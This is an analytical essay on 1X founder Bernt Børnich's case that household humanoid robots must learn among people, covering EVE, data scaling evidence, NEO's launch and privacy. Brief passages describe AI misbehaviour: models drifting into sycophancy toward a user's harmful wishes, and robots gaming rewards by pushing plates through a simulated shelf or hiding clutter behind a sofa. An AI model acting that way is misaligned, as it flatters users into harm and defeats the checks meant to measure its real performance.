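# Bernt Børnich's view that robots must learn by living among people

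## How warehouse work led Børnich to the home, 2014 to 2024

Bernt Børnich is a Norwegian roboticist and the founder and chief executive of 1X, which builds humanoid robots for homes. He holds that machines become intelligent through varied experience of the physical and social world, and that homes supply more of this experience than factories do. He therefore thinks robots need to go out among people in large numbers to learn. Robots "have to live and learn among us", he said on NVIDIA's AI podcast. His examples of such learning were being careful around a pet and holding a door open for an elderly person.

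Embodiment means having a body that senses the world and acts on it, and "embodied AI" is software that learns through such a body. Training data are the recorded examples a model learns from. For a robot, one example might pair what the cameras saw with the movements the motors made. Companies that build chatbots could start with text from the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so robot companies have to produce much of their own data. They often use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance and the software later learns to copy what the person did. Roboticists call the shortage of such examples the data gap, and Børnich's case for the home is largely about where to collect the missing examples.

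### EVE goes to work

In an August 2025 interview, Børnich said he decided to build humanoids when he was 11 (Moonshots Podcast, *moonshots ep188 humanoid robots home transcript*, 2025). Honda's walking robot Asimo was his model. He took a bachelor's degree in robotics and nano-electronics in Oslo, then worked as an engineer on industrial embedded systems. According to Segal's *1X* (2025), he and three others founded Halodi Robotics in the Norwegian town of Moss in May 2014. The company became 1X in 2023.

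Halodi spent its first years developing motors. Robot joints commonly use high-ratio gears, which add friction and inertia and make the limb harder to control precisely. Halodi wanted a strong arm that was safe to stand next to, so its Revo1 motor drove the joints through cables instead.

In 2025, Børnich said the reasoning from the beginning had been that a robot whose intelligence could keep growing would have to live among people, so it had to be safe, capable and cheap. The hardware supports what he said about safety, but the idea about learning is harder to find in the company's early statements. In 2019, Nash's *Halodi Robotics EVEr3 a Full Size Humanoid Robot* presented the company's first humanoid as a platform for research questions. As late as 2022, Halodi listed its markets as security, retail, logistics and healthcare, with no mention of homes.

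That first humanoid, EVE, has a human-like torso and arms on a wheeled base. 1X's product page, *EVE*, lists it at 6 feet 2 inches and 192 pounds. In July 2017, Halodi showed it in public sorting warehouse products and doing simple kitchen tasks. In January 2019, the company showed it finding its own way around a warehouse. Early paying customers included an Italian packaging firm, a Norwegian retail technology supplier, a Norwegian hospital and a Belgian organisation that cares for elderly people.

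The largest order was for security work. In March 2022 Halodi Robotics (2022) announced an agreement to supply 140 humanoids to ADT Commercial, an American commercial security company. A robot would patrol a building, and if it found something out of place, a guard would put on a virtual reality headset to see and hear through the robot and control its arms. Segal puts the cost of building each robot at about 1 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $100,000) and the lease at about 500,000 kroner a year, which would have made the contract worth about 70 million kroner annually.

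The 140 is the number of robots in the contract, and it is little guide to how many went to work. Later in 2022, ADT was still collecting feedback from pilot partners and counted more than 180 enhancements since March, according to its *Showing Off Our Humanoid Robotics and Indoor Drones at GSX*. In January 2023 it was still "developing" the robot, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ADT enters guarding market with humanoid robots and drones* (2023). Demaitre (2024), in *1X Technologies raises $100M Series B to advance NEO humanoid robot*, dates the partnership to 2020 and puts it at 150 to 250 robots, but Halodi's own release is the better guide to the deal.

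### From programmed services to learned behaviour

In that 2022 release, Halodi described its robots as performing "pre-programmed services" with the help of AI. Within about a year the company had changed its approach. It hired Eric Jang, a robotics researcher from Google, to lead its AI work. In *Leaving 1X*, Jang (2026) recalls a firm of about 40 people in Norway and two in Texas, and a field full of sceptics who asked why the robots should have legs, why they should work in the home and not the factory, and how anyone would gather enough data.

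The new approach was end-to-end learning, in which engineers train one neural network to turn camera images directly into movements instead of writing separate code for seeing, planning and moving. 1X put such a system on EVE for patrolling in 2023 and described it in a post in early 2024. The network sent commands to the wheels, arms, grippers, torso and head ten times a second. Staff had collected demonstrations of cleaning, tidying, picking things up and interacting with people across 30 EVE robots, and used them to train a "base model" with a broad set of behaviours. The team then trained copies of this model on narrower material, for example first on doors in general and then on one specific door. 1X wrote that, with the base model in place, a new skill took only a few minutes of data collection and some training on a desktop computer.

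That last detail is some of the better evidence from the EVE years for Børnich's view, and he seems to emphasize it less than he could. If varied earlier experience lets a robot learn a new skill in minutes, that variety is worth the effort of collecting it. But the post reported no success rates, so it is hard to know how well the robots performed skills learned that quickly.

The operators who collected the data also began training the models themselves, so they quickly found out whether their demonstrations were any good. Jang (2024), in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)*, said that, to his knowledge, 1X was the first robotics company to work this way. He also gave a commercial reason to avoid specialising. Most robotics companies provide value today by doing a narrow job, such as mowing lawns or picking packages, but he thought companies that start this way never seem to break out of their niche.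 The alternative was general-purpose hardware running general-purpose software, which he conceded nobody had yet made work.

In March 2023 1X closed a $23.5 million round led by OpenAI's startup fund, and in January 2024 it raised another $100 million. In the announcement of the second round, *Series B* (2024), Børnich said the next milestone was to scale up data collection for embodied AI and to offer NEO, a two-legged humanoid, to consumers. The company said it would keep supporting its logistics and guarding clients, but the new robot was for homes.

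Børnich told Demaitre that month that he wanted to collect footage of moving and handling things from the robot's own point of view, along with dialogue and social interaction. He said handling objects in places like homes mattered most. At that point 1X had 20 robots gathering data in its studio, 12 full-time operators, and some EVEs at a client's site.

Later in 2024, Børnich told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that the gap in training data was still huge, but he argued that it was easier to close in the home than in a warehouse or factory (Oitzman, 2025, *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*). Oitzman writes that the company turned solely to the home market in August 2024, when it unveiled its plans for NEO. The company still offered EVE for industrial use and kept training its models on EVE's recordings.

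### The 20-to-40-hour plateau

Børnich argues that a home is easier than a warehouse, even though it is messier and anyone trying to get a robot to work reliably would normally pick the tidier place. He reasons that intelligence comes from diversity in the data, and his main evidence is what happened to EVE.

Børnich told the Moonshots hosts that 1X had "some real data" from using EVE robots for guarding and logistics in 2022 and 2023. After 20 to 40 hours on a given job, he said, the robots would "kind of plateau", and more data from that job no longer improved them. A robot that moved a cup from one spot to another all day plateaued at about 20 hours. One that patrolled a building and opened doors met more variety and kept improving for 40 hours or more. He saw no path from there to general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any task a person can, which he names as 1X's goal.

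TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025) summarizes an interview from June, two months earlier, and puts the factory plateau at a slightly different 20 to 30 hours of useful training data. The difference hardly affects the argument, since under either range a robot working full time would run out of new things to learn in about a week.

The larger difficulty is that 1X does not appear to have published the measurements behind either range. It has published other findings from EVE. The Decoder reported that the company collected thousands of hours of video of EVE working in homes and offices, and showed a T-shirt-folding model whose performance fell over 50 days. 1X attributes such swings to changes in the robot's surroundings. This gives Børnich's view some indirect support, because it suggests that a skill learned under one set of conditions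 can decline when those conditions change, but it does not show that learning levels off at 20 or 40 hours.

Børnich did not say how well the robots were doing when they levelled off, and without the curve, the plateau has several possible explanations. The robots may have been moving the cup correctly every time, with nothing left to learn. If they were still dropping, say, one cup in five, the limit could have been the network or the way 1X trained them.

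Network size is a plausible cause of the plateau. In 1X's *AI Update*, a 2024 post about EVE, Jang wrote that when one network with fewer than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) handled many tasks, adding data to fix one task often made it worse at others. A bigger network could ease the problem but took longer to train. This problem came from mixing tasks, so it cannot by itself explain a plateau on a single task. It does show that 1X's networks were small enough for size to matter, and that more varied data did not automatically improve performance.

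The training method may also limit how much a robot learns. A robot that learns by copying an operator may stall near the operator's level, even if it could get better at the same task another way. Børnich said in 2025 that 1X's newer hands learn to manipulate objects better through trial and error than an operator can show them.

The sample was probably small too. Halodi was still describing pre-programmed services in March 2022, and 1X says its robots began patrolling with learned behavior in 2023, so the guarding figure must come mostly from a short period of work with a few dozen robots at most.

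*Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, from the rival American humanoid company Figure, reports that eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations were enough for a capable package-handling robot. That fits Børnich's picture of narrow work as quick to learn. But Figure kept improving the robot's performance at the same job. Its *Scaling Helix* reports that the time per package dropped from about 5.0 to 4.05 seconds and the share of labels facing the right way for the scanner rose from about 70% to about 95%, on a wider range of packages. Figure credits both more data and changes to the model, so the gain can't be attributed to data alone. It also called small-package logistics an ideal place for AI to learn, because the packages and scenes keep changing. The two companies seem to agree that robots learn from variety, but they disagree about how much of it a warehouse contains.

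Even if Børnich's number is right, it shows only that repeating one task stops helping. His conclusion depends on a comparison with a fleet whose robots work in a hundred different plants and change jobs every week, and the number does not show that such a fleet would stop learning. He has a decent practical reply, though he did not spell it out. A factory buys a robot to do one job and keeps it there. If the robot works 2,000 hours a year and learns for only 40 of them, its manufacturer learns nothing from the other 98%. A manufacturer that wanted varied factory data would have to keep moving its robots off jobs they had just mastered, and few customers would pay for that.

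A home robot also repeats tasks, such as loading the same dishwasher and folding the same family's shirts. When the Moonshots hosts asked for the equivalent number of hours in a home, Børnich answered, "We don't know yet." He said 1X did not see a cap at its current scale. That was a reasonable answer in August 2025, but it leaves the comparison without a figure for the home, and the other figure is only rough.

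### Rivals who started in factories

Figure and Tesla took their humanoids to factories first. Segal dates Figure's agreement to put robots in BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to February 2024, about a month after 1X announced that NEO would go to consumers. Børnich gave a commercial reason for staying out of factories, saying that there is always a better automation system than a humanoid for any specific problem. On that view, a humanoid is worth using only if it does many things at scale.

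Børnich's rivals also expect humanoids to end up in homes. Oitzman notes that Brett Adcock, who runs Figure, and Elon Musk of Tesla have both called the home the biggest opportunity for humanoids, and in 2025 both planned to ship household robots by the end of 2026. In 2024, Jang had grouped their companies with Børnich's as builders of general-purpose machines. They disagree with Børnich about whether to start in factories or homes, and whether factory work delays the learning that homes require.

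Figure's record suggests the delay need not be long. Its robots positioned sheet metal at BMW during a ten-month run that covered more than 30,000 vehicles, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, and a partnership with the property company Brookfield gave it access to video from 100,000 homes. By 2026 it was livestreaming robots that sorted packages for more than 17 hours and had shown one working at a dishwasher for four minutes without human help, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Both were Figure's own demonstrations. Figure looked for variety in people's homes, as Børnich would have advised, but without first putting its robots in them.

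## Why he says intelligence needs a body and varied homes, 2025

In his April 2025 TED talk, *Meet NEO, Your Robot Butler in Training*, Børnich (2025) had the robot vacuum and water plants on stage. Segal quotes the opening, which is about labour becoming as easy to summon as electric light. Bhargava, who picked out the talk from that week's, took its main point to be Børnich's case for the home over the factory.

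Børnich explained his reasons at length on the Moonshots Podcast in August, and more bluntly in a video talk for the SK AI Summit in Seoul. They amount to five claims, about diversity, social life, action, language and simulation. A reader can accept some without accepting the rest, and some have stronger evidence than others.

### Variety in the data

Børnich called diversity "the one metric for intelligence" and said that a robot's setting and its body both limit it. He drew the lesson about setting from EVE's plateau. The body matters because a robot that can't shift an object within its grip, fold cloth or hold something delicate will never collect data from doing so. He wanted as much diversity as possible from both, which is partly why each of NEO's hands has 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move).

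When a robot fails at a task, it can be hard to tell whether the body or the network caused the failure. 1X tests this by putting its best teleoperator in control. If the operator can do the task, the hardware can too, and Børnich thinks the right network will learn it given enough data. He conceded that this doesn't yet produce a robot that carries its skills over to unfamiliar tasks, as language models do.

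1X's safety rules also limit the data its robots can collect. NEO is light and soft, so it is unlikely to injure anyone it bumps into, but that doesn't protect people if it is carrying a kettle of boiling water. Børnich therefore ruled out cooking for the first customers. That is sensible, but cooking accounts for much of the variety in a home, and the early robots would miss that variety.

Other researchers had already measured how much variety helps. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations from people using a hand-held gripper that records its own movements, then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

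For each task, they recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places. They trained networks on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places, using from a small fraction to all of the demonstrations, and tested each network in eight new places. In a parallel experiment, they kept the place fixed and varied the object.

Training in more places improved the results, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Adding demonstrations in the same places helped at first and then hardly at all, and networks trained on half of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on the full set. The robots adapted to new objects more easily than to new places. With eight training objects, they scored above 0.8 out of 1 on objects they had never handled, and with 32 they scored above 0.9.

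The team then developed a method from these results and tested it on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

This supports Børnich's view of data well, and includes the kind of curves that 1X has not published for EVE's plateau. It helps his case for putting robots in homes less, because people got the variety by carrying a cheap gripper from place to place, and about 32 places were enough.

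The improvement also roughly followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of places removed a similar share of the remaining error. If that held at larger scales, going from 5,000 homes to 10,000 would cut the remaining error by about the same proportion as going from 16 to 32.

Børnich could answer that each of these networks learned only one task. Lin and colleagues didn't study whether a network could handle new tasks, because they expected that to require vast amounts of data from thousands of tasks. A robot meant to do almost anything in a house would have to handle new tasks, and their experiment doesn't show how many homes it would need to train in.

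The American company Physical Intelligence came closer to what Børnich wants. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, in homes that were not in its training data. It could hang up towels and make beds. The training set included about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots working in real homes, which ten robots could collect in a 40-hour week.

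Those robots supplied only a small part of the model's training data. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came instead from robots fixed in one place, laboratory recordings, and web data such as captioned images and questions about pictures. In a later phase, the team added instructions that people had spoken to guide a robot through a job step by step.

Black and colleagues argue that collecting more robot data cannot by itself cover enough situations for a long task like cleaning a kitchen. They got a robot to work in unfamiliar homes by mixing many kinds of data, with fairly little from homes. They call this a proof of concept, and starting work in an unfamiliar kitchen is easier than working there reliably for a year. The result supports Børnich's view that variety matters, but it makes the need for a very large fleet less obvious. A fleet might still be the best source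 of rare situations and unusual chores, which a few hundred hours of data would mostly miss.

### The coffee cup

Børnich also thinks homes matter because so much work is social. His example is a coffee cup on a table. It may be empty, dirty or waiting for a refill, or its owner may keep the same cup all day. A robot can see the cup clearly and still not know whether to take it away. He said nearly every task has this social side, since most of the world's labour happens around other people.

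Børnich argues that social situations both add variety to the data and teach robots manners. NVIDIA emphasized the second argument when it introduced his podcast appearance, saying that humans learn norms and values from each other. A robot in a warehouse at night has few chances to learn how people behave around a sleeping dog or a guest, so homes do seem to offer social experience that is hard to get elsewhere.

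Living among people gives a robot examples, but it also needs to know which behaviour people wanted. Suppose NEO clears a half-full cup and the owner says nothing. The owner may have been pleased, in another room, or tired of complaining. The robot can often check for itself whether it completed the physical task, such as getting the cup to the dishwasher without dropping it, but the video doesn't show whether it should have moved the cup at all.

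NVIDIA lists expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning among 1X's methods. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a score for how well it did. Both methods depend on some source of judgement about what the robot should do. Børnich suggests that the owner can say "bad robot" and hope it does better next time. That helps, but the model still has to infer whether the mistake was taking that cup, taking any half-full cup, or touching the desk.

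The robot can also learn by watching. If its owner drinks from one mug from breakfast until evening, that is decent evidence that the robot should leave the mug out during the day. But the family next door may want every cup put in the sink. For this sort of reason, Børnich expects each robot to do some of its learning privately, so that the robots share a common base without all being the same.

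One of the Moonshots hosts worried about a robot giving an ageing mother shots of scotch whenever she asked. Børnich said this was the hardest of the host's examples, because models tend towards sycophancy and end up doing whatever people ask. The mother would approve of the wrong behaviour, so more time in her home would reinforce it.

When the conversation returned to the scotch, he talked about keeping robots away from dangerous objects and testing new models before release. Those answers address physical safety, but not whose wishes the robot should follow when the mother, her children and her doctor disagree.

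### What video and simulators leave out

Børnich's argument about action starts with how a person picks up a cup. The person already has a rough idea of how the world works and wants to get the cup. They reach for it, knowing what action they took, and see what happens. Someone watching the same scene on YouTube sees only what happens, because the video doesn't record the person's goal or the commands sent to their muscles.

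He compared this to the scientific method, in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, tests it, looks at the result and tries again. He said that was "just not possible with internet data". According to TBPN Digest, he had argued in June for training a large transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on records of what a robot planned, what it did and what happened as a result.

He is right that most videos lack this information, but a robot isn't the only way to get it. People in cooking videos often say what they are doing and why. The gripper Lin and colleagues used recorded hand movements along with the pictures, without a robot present. By January 2026, 1X itself was reporting a model that learned from internet-scale video before training on robot data (1X, 2026, *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*).

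These sources mostly lack the robot's own mistakes, such as a failed attempt that shows how NEO's fingers let a glass slip. A person's demonstration shows only how a human hand picks it up. If Børnich means that robots need some experience of their own mistakes, he seems very likely to be right, but he didn't give a figure for how much they need.

Børnich thinks simulation is the wrong choice in practice, because simulated physics is far from real physics and closing the gap takes an enormous amount of computing. A simulator could in principle supply any number of actions and mistakes without damaging anything, and he admitted it was hard to prove that this wouldn't work.

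Segal reports that 1X thinks conventional simulators struggle with soft objects, cluttered homes and movements with several points of contact at once. TBPN Digest gives the example of peeling a shrimp. A simulator would have to model the wet shell, the flesh and the pressure of each finger fairly accurately.

OODA Loop's *1X Technologies CEO Bornich says humanoid robots will usher in everyday physical AI* reports two more objections he raised in Seoul. He said that a virtual environment can't perfectly reproduce people, and that agents in simulators often learn the wrong thing by exploiting flaws in the system. For example, if a simulator miscalculates what happens when a plate presses against a shelf, a robot rewarded for putting plates away might learn to push them through the shelf. It would get a perfect score in the simulator but break plates in a real kitchen.

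The real world has no bugs of that sort, but a robot in a real home can still exploit a badly chosen score. A robot rewarded whenever the living room looks tidy could earn its reward by hiding everything behind the sofa. Børnich's objection is therefore stronger for physics than for behaviour, because behaviour can be scored wrongly as easily in a real house as in a simulated one.

In *Meet Bernt Bornich CEO of 1X*, notes on an interview from around early 2024, forum member Chris reports Børnich saying that a humanoid needs millions of examples to learn a task in simulation but only hundreds in the real world. A gap that large would matter a great deal, but the claim is secondhand, and the notes don't specify a task or success rate.

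Børnich objects to making a conventional simulator the main place where a robot learns, but he doesn't reject simulation altogether. He told the Moonshots hosts that internet, simulated and synthetic data are all useful for getting a robot started, since nobody wants one that begins by moving at random. 1X also tests new software inside a world model, a simulator that learns from recordings instead of relying on hand-written physics.

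### Language as an addition

Asked why 1X builds its own AI instead of using one from a large lab, Børnich said "intelligence does not begin with language". He described language as a human invention that compresses meaning and instructions very efficiently. He thought the core of intelligence is spatial and temporal, and lies in how a person sees and feels the world around them. He expected models that start from those senses and add text later to be more intelligent than models that start from language.

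To explain why, he described training a model to generate video from written descriptions alone. He said it might eventually produce something useful with enough text, but nobody would choose that method when they could train on video. He also called chatbots' understanding of the world "a facade" that falls away when someone probes it, although he expected that understanding to improve.

The video example makes sense for a model that produces video, but it doesn't show that a robot should learn language last. π0.5 is a fairly direct counterexample. Black and colleagues started with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then trained it to control robots. When someone tells it to clean a kitchen, it first generates a smaller instruction, such as picking up the plate, and then the movements for that step.

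Language lets a robot draw on knowledge from the web, such as which drawer to open or what a drying rack looks like, and break a long chore into parts. Segal says that 1X's NEO was running in June 2025 on Redwood, a model with 160 million parameters that takes language goals along with camera images, while a separate language model off the robot interpreted spoken commands.

By 2025, a robot trained with the language-first method had already worked in kitchens it had never seen. This doesn't show that starting from language is the best way to build robot intelligence, because π0.5 was not compared with a model that learned from touch and movement first. Such a model might turn out better, but Børnich's preference for that approach was a bet on future models.

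### How strong the claim about bodies is

Børnich has described the need for a body in quite different terms at different times. He was most careful in August 2025, when he told the Moonshots Podcast, "I don't have rigorous proof that embodiment is needed." He said he did have very strong proof that it was "a way easier path" from an engineering perspective. He also said "we don't know" how far learning by trial and error in the real world could take robots.

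He sounded much surer in a talk in Seoul. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that "only" trial and error directly in the real world can achieve true growth in intelligence. The quotation comes from a news brief, so the "only" could partly reflect translation or editing.

Chris records both versions from the earlier interview, in consecutive bullet points. The first is that building AGI without a body is inefficient, and the second is that current training has reached its limits and real-world embodiment is the only option. Børnich may have said both, since founders often argue for a bet as the better option and then sell it as the only one.

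Some of his other remarks are only about robots, though they can sound like claims about all intelligence. In Bridges' *1X at 10* he called safety and affordability "the only way" to have robots live and learn among people "on the path to AGI", which is a claim about what a home robot must be like. His line on NVIDIA's podcast about living among us was also about what robots need, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of AI becoming intelligent some other way.

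Børnich told the Moonshots hosts that other body shapes would work, but that he knew of none as general as the human one, and that people can more easily pass knowledge to a machine built like them. He expects humanoids to be a phase, after which robots will split into specialised types, as computers did.

By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence against the "only option" version of his view. In December 2026 Radar Digital reported, in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, that a team of AI agents working with the mathematician Carlo Pagano had proved one case of a set of number theory predictions from the 1980s. The agents ran on a version of Google's Gemini 4 and did this without a robot body.

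Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new Fable model had reached 41.3%.

That still leaves most of the projects undone. The same month, Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. Even so, systems trained without a body improved so much after early 2024 that it is hard to argue such training had reached its limit by then.

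Børnich's claim that learning with a body is the "easier path" is easier to defend, depending on the goal. If the goal is reasoning, programming and office work, systems without bodies got there sooner, and he seems to have been wrong about which path was easier. If the goal is general intelligence as 1X uses the term, meaning the ability to handle almost any task a person can, then a system that can prove theorems but can't load a dishwasher doesn't qualify, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out the work he cares about most.

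That defence doesn't support Børnich's more interesting claim, though, which was that learning through a body would make a model more intelligent in general. Success at housework wouldn't establish this, since any machine needs a body to load a dishwasher. He would need a model that began with physical experience and then did better at other things too.

His point about goals, actions and results may be stronger than his point about bodies. One of the Moonshots hosts observed that an AI, like a programmer, can write code, see it fail and try something else. An AI can get similar feedback in mathematics when a computer can check its proofs. If this feedback is part of why AI advanced so quickly in those fields, Børnich was right that models learn by acting, but wrong if he thought they needed a body to do it.

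He also has an argument for humanoids that doesn't depend on how models learn. Later in the Moonshots interview, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, needs better data and more data centres, power and chips. Humanoids could help by gathering the data and doing the building. Without them, he said, the world would probably run into basic shortages before reaching superintelligence.

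He made a similar case about solving the hardest problems in science, saying "this is not going to happen without humanoids". Someone has to build the particle accelerators and enormous biotech labs and run the experiments. Humanoids would do much of this work at first, then build specialised automation to take over most of it and fill any remaining gaps themselves.

Proofs in mathematics don't count against this argument, because they need no laboratory. But the argument rests on a shortage of labour, and people or other machines could supply some of that labour. Børnich himself described a future in which a "godlike AI in the sky" directs people through their glasses to carry out its experiments. He said he didn't want that future, but gave no reason to think it couldn't work.

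## The plan to learn from robots in customers' homes, 2025

Børnich planned to sell robots before they were reliable and improve them using the data they recorded in their owners' homes. He described this plan in two interviews in the summer of 2025, and 1X began taking orders that October.

### The learning loop

1X first trains its model on internet data, simulation and demonstrations by teleoperators. The robot then goes into a home while it still often fails. TBPN Digest, summarizing the June interview, gives a success rate of perhaps 50%.

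Suppose the owner asks the robot to put the milk in the fridge. The robot records what it saw, what it was trying to do, the movements it made and where the milk ended up. The training process rewards what the robot did if the milk is in the fridge, and gives it a correction if the milk is on the floor. Børnich told the Moonshots Podcast that robots learn more from their failures than from their successes, and 1X (2025) wrote that its Redwood model trains on both.

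A success rate near 50% is a good starting point statistically, because a yes-or-no outcome carries the most information, one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a 95% success rate the average is about 0.29 bits, and a robot that always fails provides none. But at 50%, the customer's robot drops about half the cartons it handles.

1X then pools the data and trains a new version of the model. Børnich described a nightly "checkpoint", in which the company confirms that the new version is better and safe, then sends it to every robot. When one of the hosts asked whether all NEOs would know how to crack an egg once one of them had learned, Børnich said they would.

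Part of the checking happens inside the world model. Engineers give the new version ordinary household requests, and the world model generates the video and forces that would follow from each movement. Automated checks look for failed tasks and unsafe behaviour. This should catch some mistakes before customers see them, but only those the world model predicts. If it wrongly predicts that a wet glass will stay in the robot's grip, the new version will pass the test and then drop the glass in a customer's kitchen.

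### Why he treats teleoperation as temporary

By August, Børnich had a NEO at home. He would leave it a list of chores to do while he was at work, such as washing the white laundry, unpacking a grocery delivery and tidying up. Teleoperators did a lot of this, and he said he didn't really care about the mix of teleoperation and autonomy as long as the work got done.

Børnich said the operators mostly give guidance, such as where to put a hand or what to grasp, and a neural network works out the motor commands. As the network learns to handle larger parts of a job, the operator has less to do and eventually isn't needed.

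Børnich thinks teleoperation doesn't deserve its bad reputation. He compared it to the example answers that people wrote to train chatbots, and blamed the reputation on companies that don't make clear when a robot is getting help.

Børnich had two reasons for wanting to move beyond teleoperation. The first was that it would require too many people. If people controlled 10,000 robots for 16 hours a day, 1X would need 20,000 operators on eight-hour shifts, before allowing for days off. The second was that NEO's fingers pick up more detail than 1X can send to an operator quickly enough, so the robot can detect things by touch that the operator can't. By January 2026, 1X was claiming that its progress no longer depended on data from operators.

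### Ten thousand robots and YouTube

Børnich told the Moonshots hosts that 10,000 robots gathering data for most of the day would collect more data than there is in the useful, non-duplicate video people upload to YouTube daily. He called this "napkin math" and said 1X didn't yet know exactly which data were most useful.

He said NEO's battery lasts about four hours and takes two hours to charge fully. A robot that only worked and charged would run for 16 hours a day, so 10,000 of them would record 160,000 hours a day.

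The usual figure for uploads to YouTube is 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day (Tubefilter, *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube*, 2019). Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) still used this figure, but it is old and may be too low. YouTube now reports uploads in videos instead of hours, at more than 20 million a day.

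The robots' 160,000 hours are about 22% of the 720,000 hours uploaded to YouTube each day, so Børnich's claim is wrong if more than 22% of that footage is useful and original. For training a robot to do housework, the useful share is probably below 22%, since much of YouTube is music, talking and video games. But if those 20 million videos average four minutes, the daily total is about 1.3 million hours and the threshold falls to 12%.

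Børnich's estimate favors the robots. He assumed that they would work whenever they weren't charging, even while the family was asleep. If each robot were active for four hours a day, the 10,000 robots would record 40,000 hours a day, less than 6% of the older YouTube figure. He also removed duplicates from YouTube's total but not from the robots', although many of their recordings would show similar tasks, such as loading dishwashers. When he made the comparison, 1X had built a little over 100 robots.

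Hours are also a poor measure of diversity. After EVE reached its plateau, another thousand hours of moving a cup around would have added a thousand hours to the estimate but taught the robot almost nothing. A better estimate would count different homes, objects and chores. YouTube might well rank higher by that measure, because people film in far more than 10,000 places, but its videos would still lack the record of goals and movements that Børnich wants.

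### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

That same month, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model of language and images. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot data, by contrast, amounted to about one year.

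Børnich's imagined fleet of 10,000 robots, running 16 hours a day, would record about 6,700 years of data annually and reach 100,000 years of data in 15 years. A fleet of 100,000 could reach that total in 18 months. Converting reading time into robot time is very rough, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, but the calculation helps explain why Børnich cares so much about mass production.

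The two agree on a good deal. Goldberg thinks teleoperation is too slow and that simulations of handling objects are unreliable, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He also thinks precise finger movements are extremely hard to recover from online video. He concludes that the data should come from real robots doing useful work, with varied tasks, objects and surroundings.

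They disagree about which work should come first. Goldberg points out that companies can't collect data from general-purpose robots that don't exist yet. He would start with jobs such as sorting packages, where the objects vary but the task and setting mostly don't, and then expand into related skills. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data this way in four years, from more than 100 million packages. It used the data to improve its sorting machines and help them learn to stack.

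Those 22 years come to about 193,000 hours, a little more than Børnich's fleet would record in a day. The data made Ambi's machines better at handling packages, but nobody would expect it to teach a robot to do laundry. Børnich would say this is why the data should come from homes. But Ambi's machines were already doing paid work, with people stepping in a few times an hour, while the home robots still needed operators for many ordinary chores.

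Goldberg also wants to combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric methods for planning an arm's path, so that robots become reliable enough for businesses to keep them running. Børnich, by contrast, relies mostly on the learned model. He said the network controls NEO's motors directly and the remaining code is only a few hundred lines.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Goldberg explained why he doubts that data alone will be enough. A sentence is a single string of words, and English speakers typically use about 20,000 different words. A hand has around 20 degrees of freedom, and the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom. If each of the 22 joints in NEO's hand had only ten positions, the hand could take 10²² shapes. People use a tiny fraction of these, so the number overstates the difficulty. Still, Børnich wanted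 this hand because it could collect more varied data, and it also needs more data to control.

### The October 2025 launch

1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. The robot cost $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, and Oitzman reports a $200 deposit. Customers could also subscribe for $499 a month, but 1X planned to ship those robots later.

In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) called NEO the first "consumer-ready" humanoid. They wrote that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For a chore it didn't know, the owner could schedule a "1X Expert", a teleoperator who would guide the robot through the job while it learned. This service is often called Expert Mode.

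When Joanna Stern tested NEO for the Wall Street Journal, the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt, nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher and twisted its arm trying to dance the Macarena, according to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). A person in a virtual reality headset was controlling it, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did none of the tasks autonomously.

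NEO's body passed 1X's own test for hardware, though slowly. But the demonstration gave no evidence of what NEO could do on its own, which mattered more to anyone thinking of spending $20,000 on one.

### Privacy and the value of the data

Børnich had acknowledged in August that early adopters were trading away some privacy, because "without the data we can't make the product better".

Børnich said that when NEO acts on its own, its recordings go into training without anyone at 1X seeing or hearing them. If staff want to look at a particular moment, they send the owner the video and ask, and they can decrypt it only if the owner agrees. Training runs 24 hours behind, so owners have a day to delete anything they don't want 1X to use.

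An operator who takes over the robot has to see the room, but people appear as blobs. The owner must approve the session and chooses which operators may connect, and the robot's lights change while an operator is in control. Børnich compared this arrangement to letting a cleaner into the house. AINews adds that the operators are in the United States, and Oitzman mentions "no go" zones that the robot never enters.

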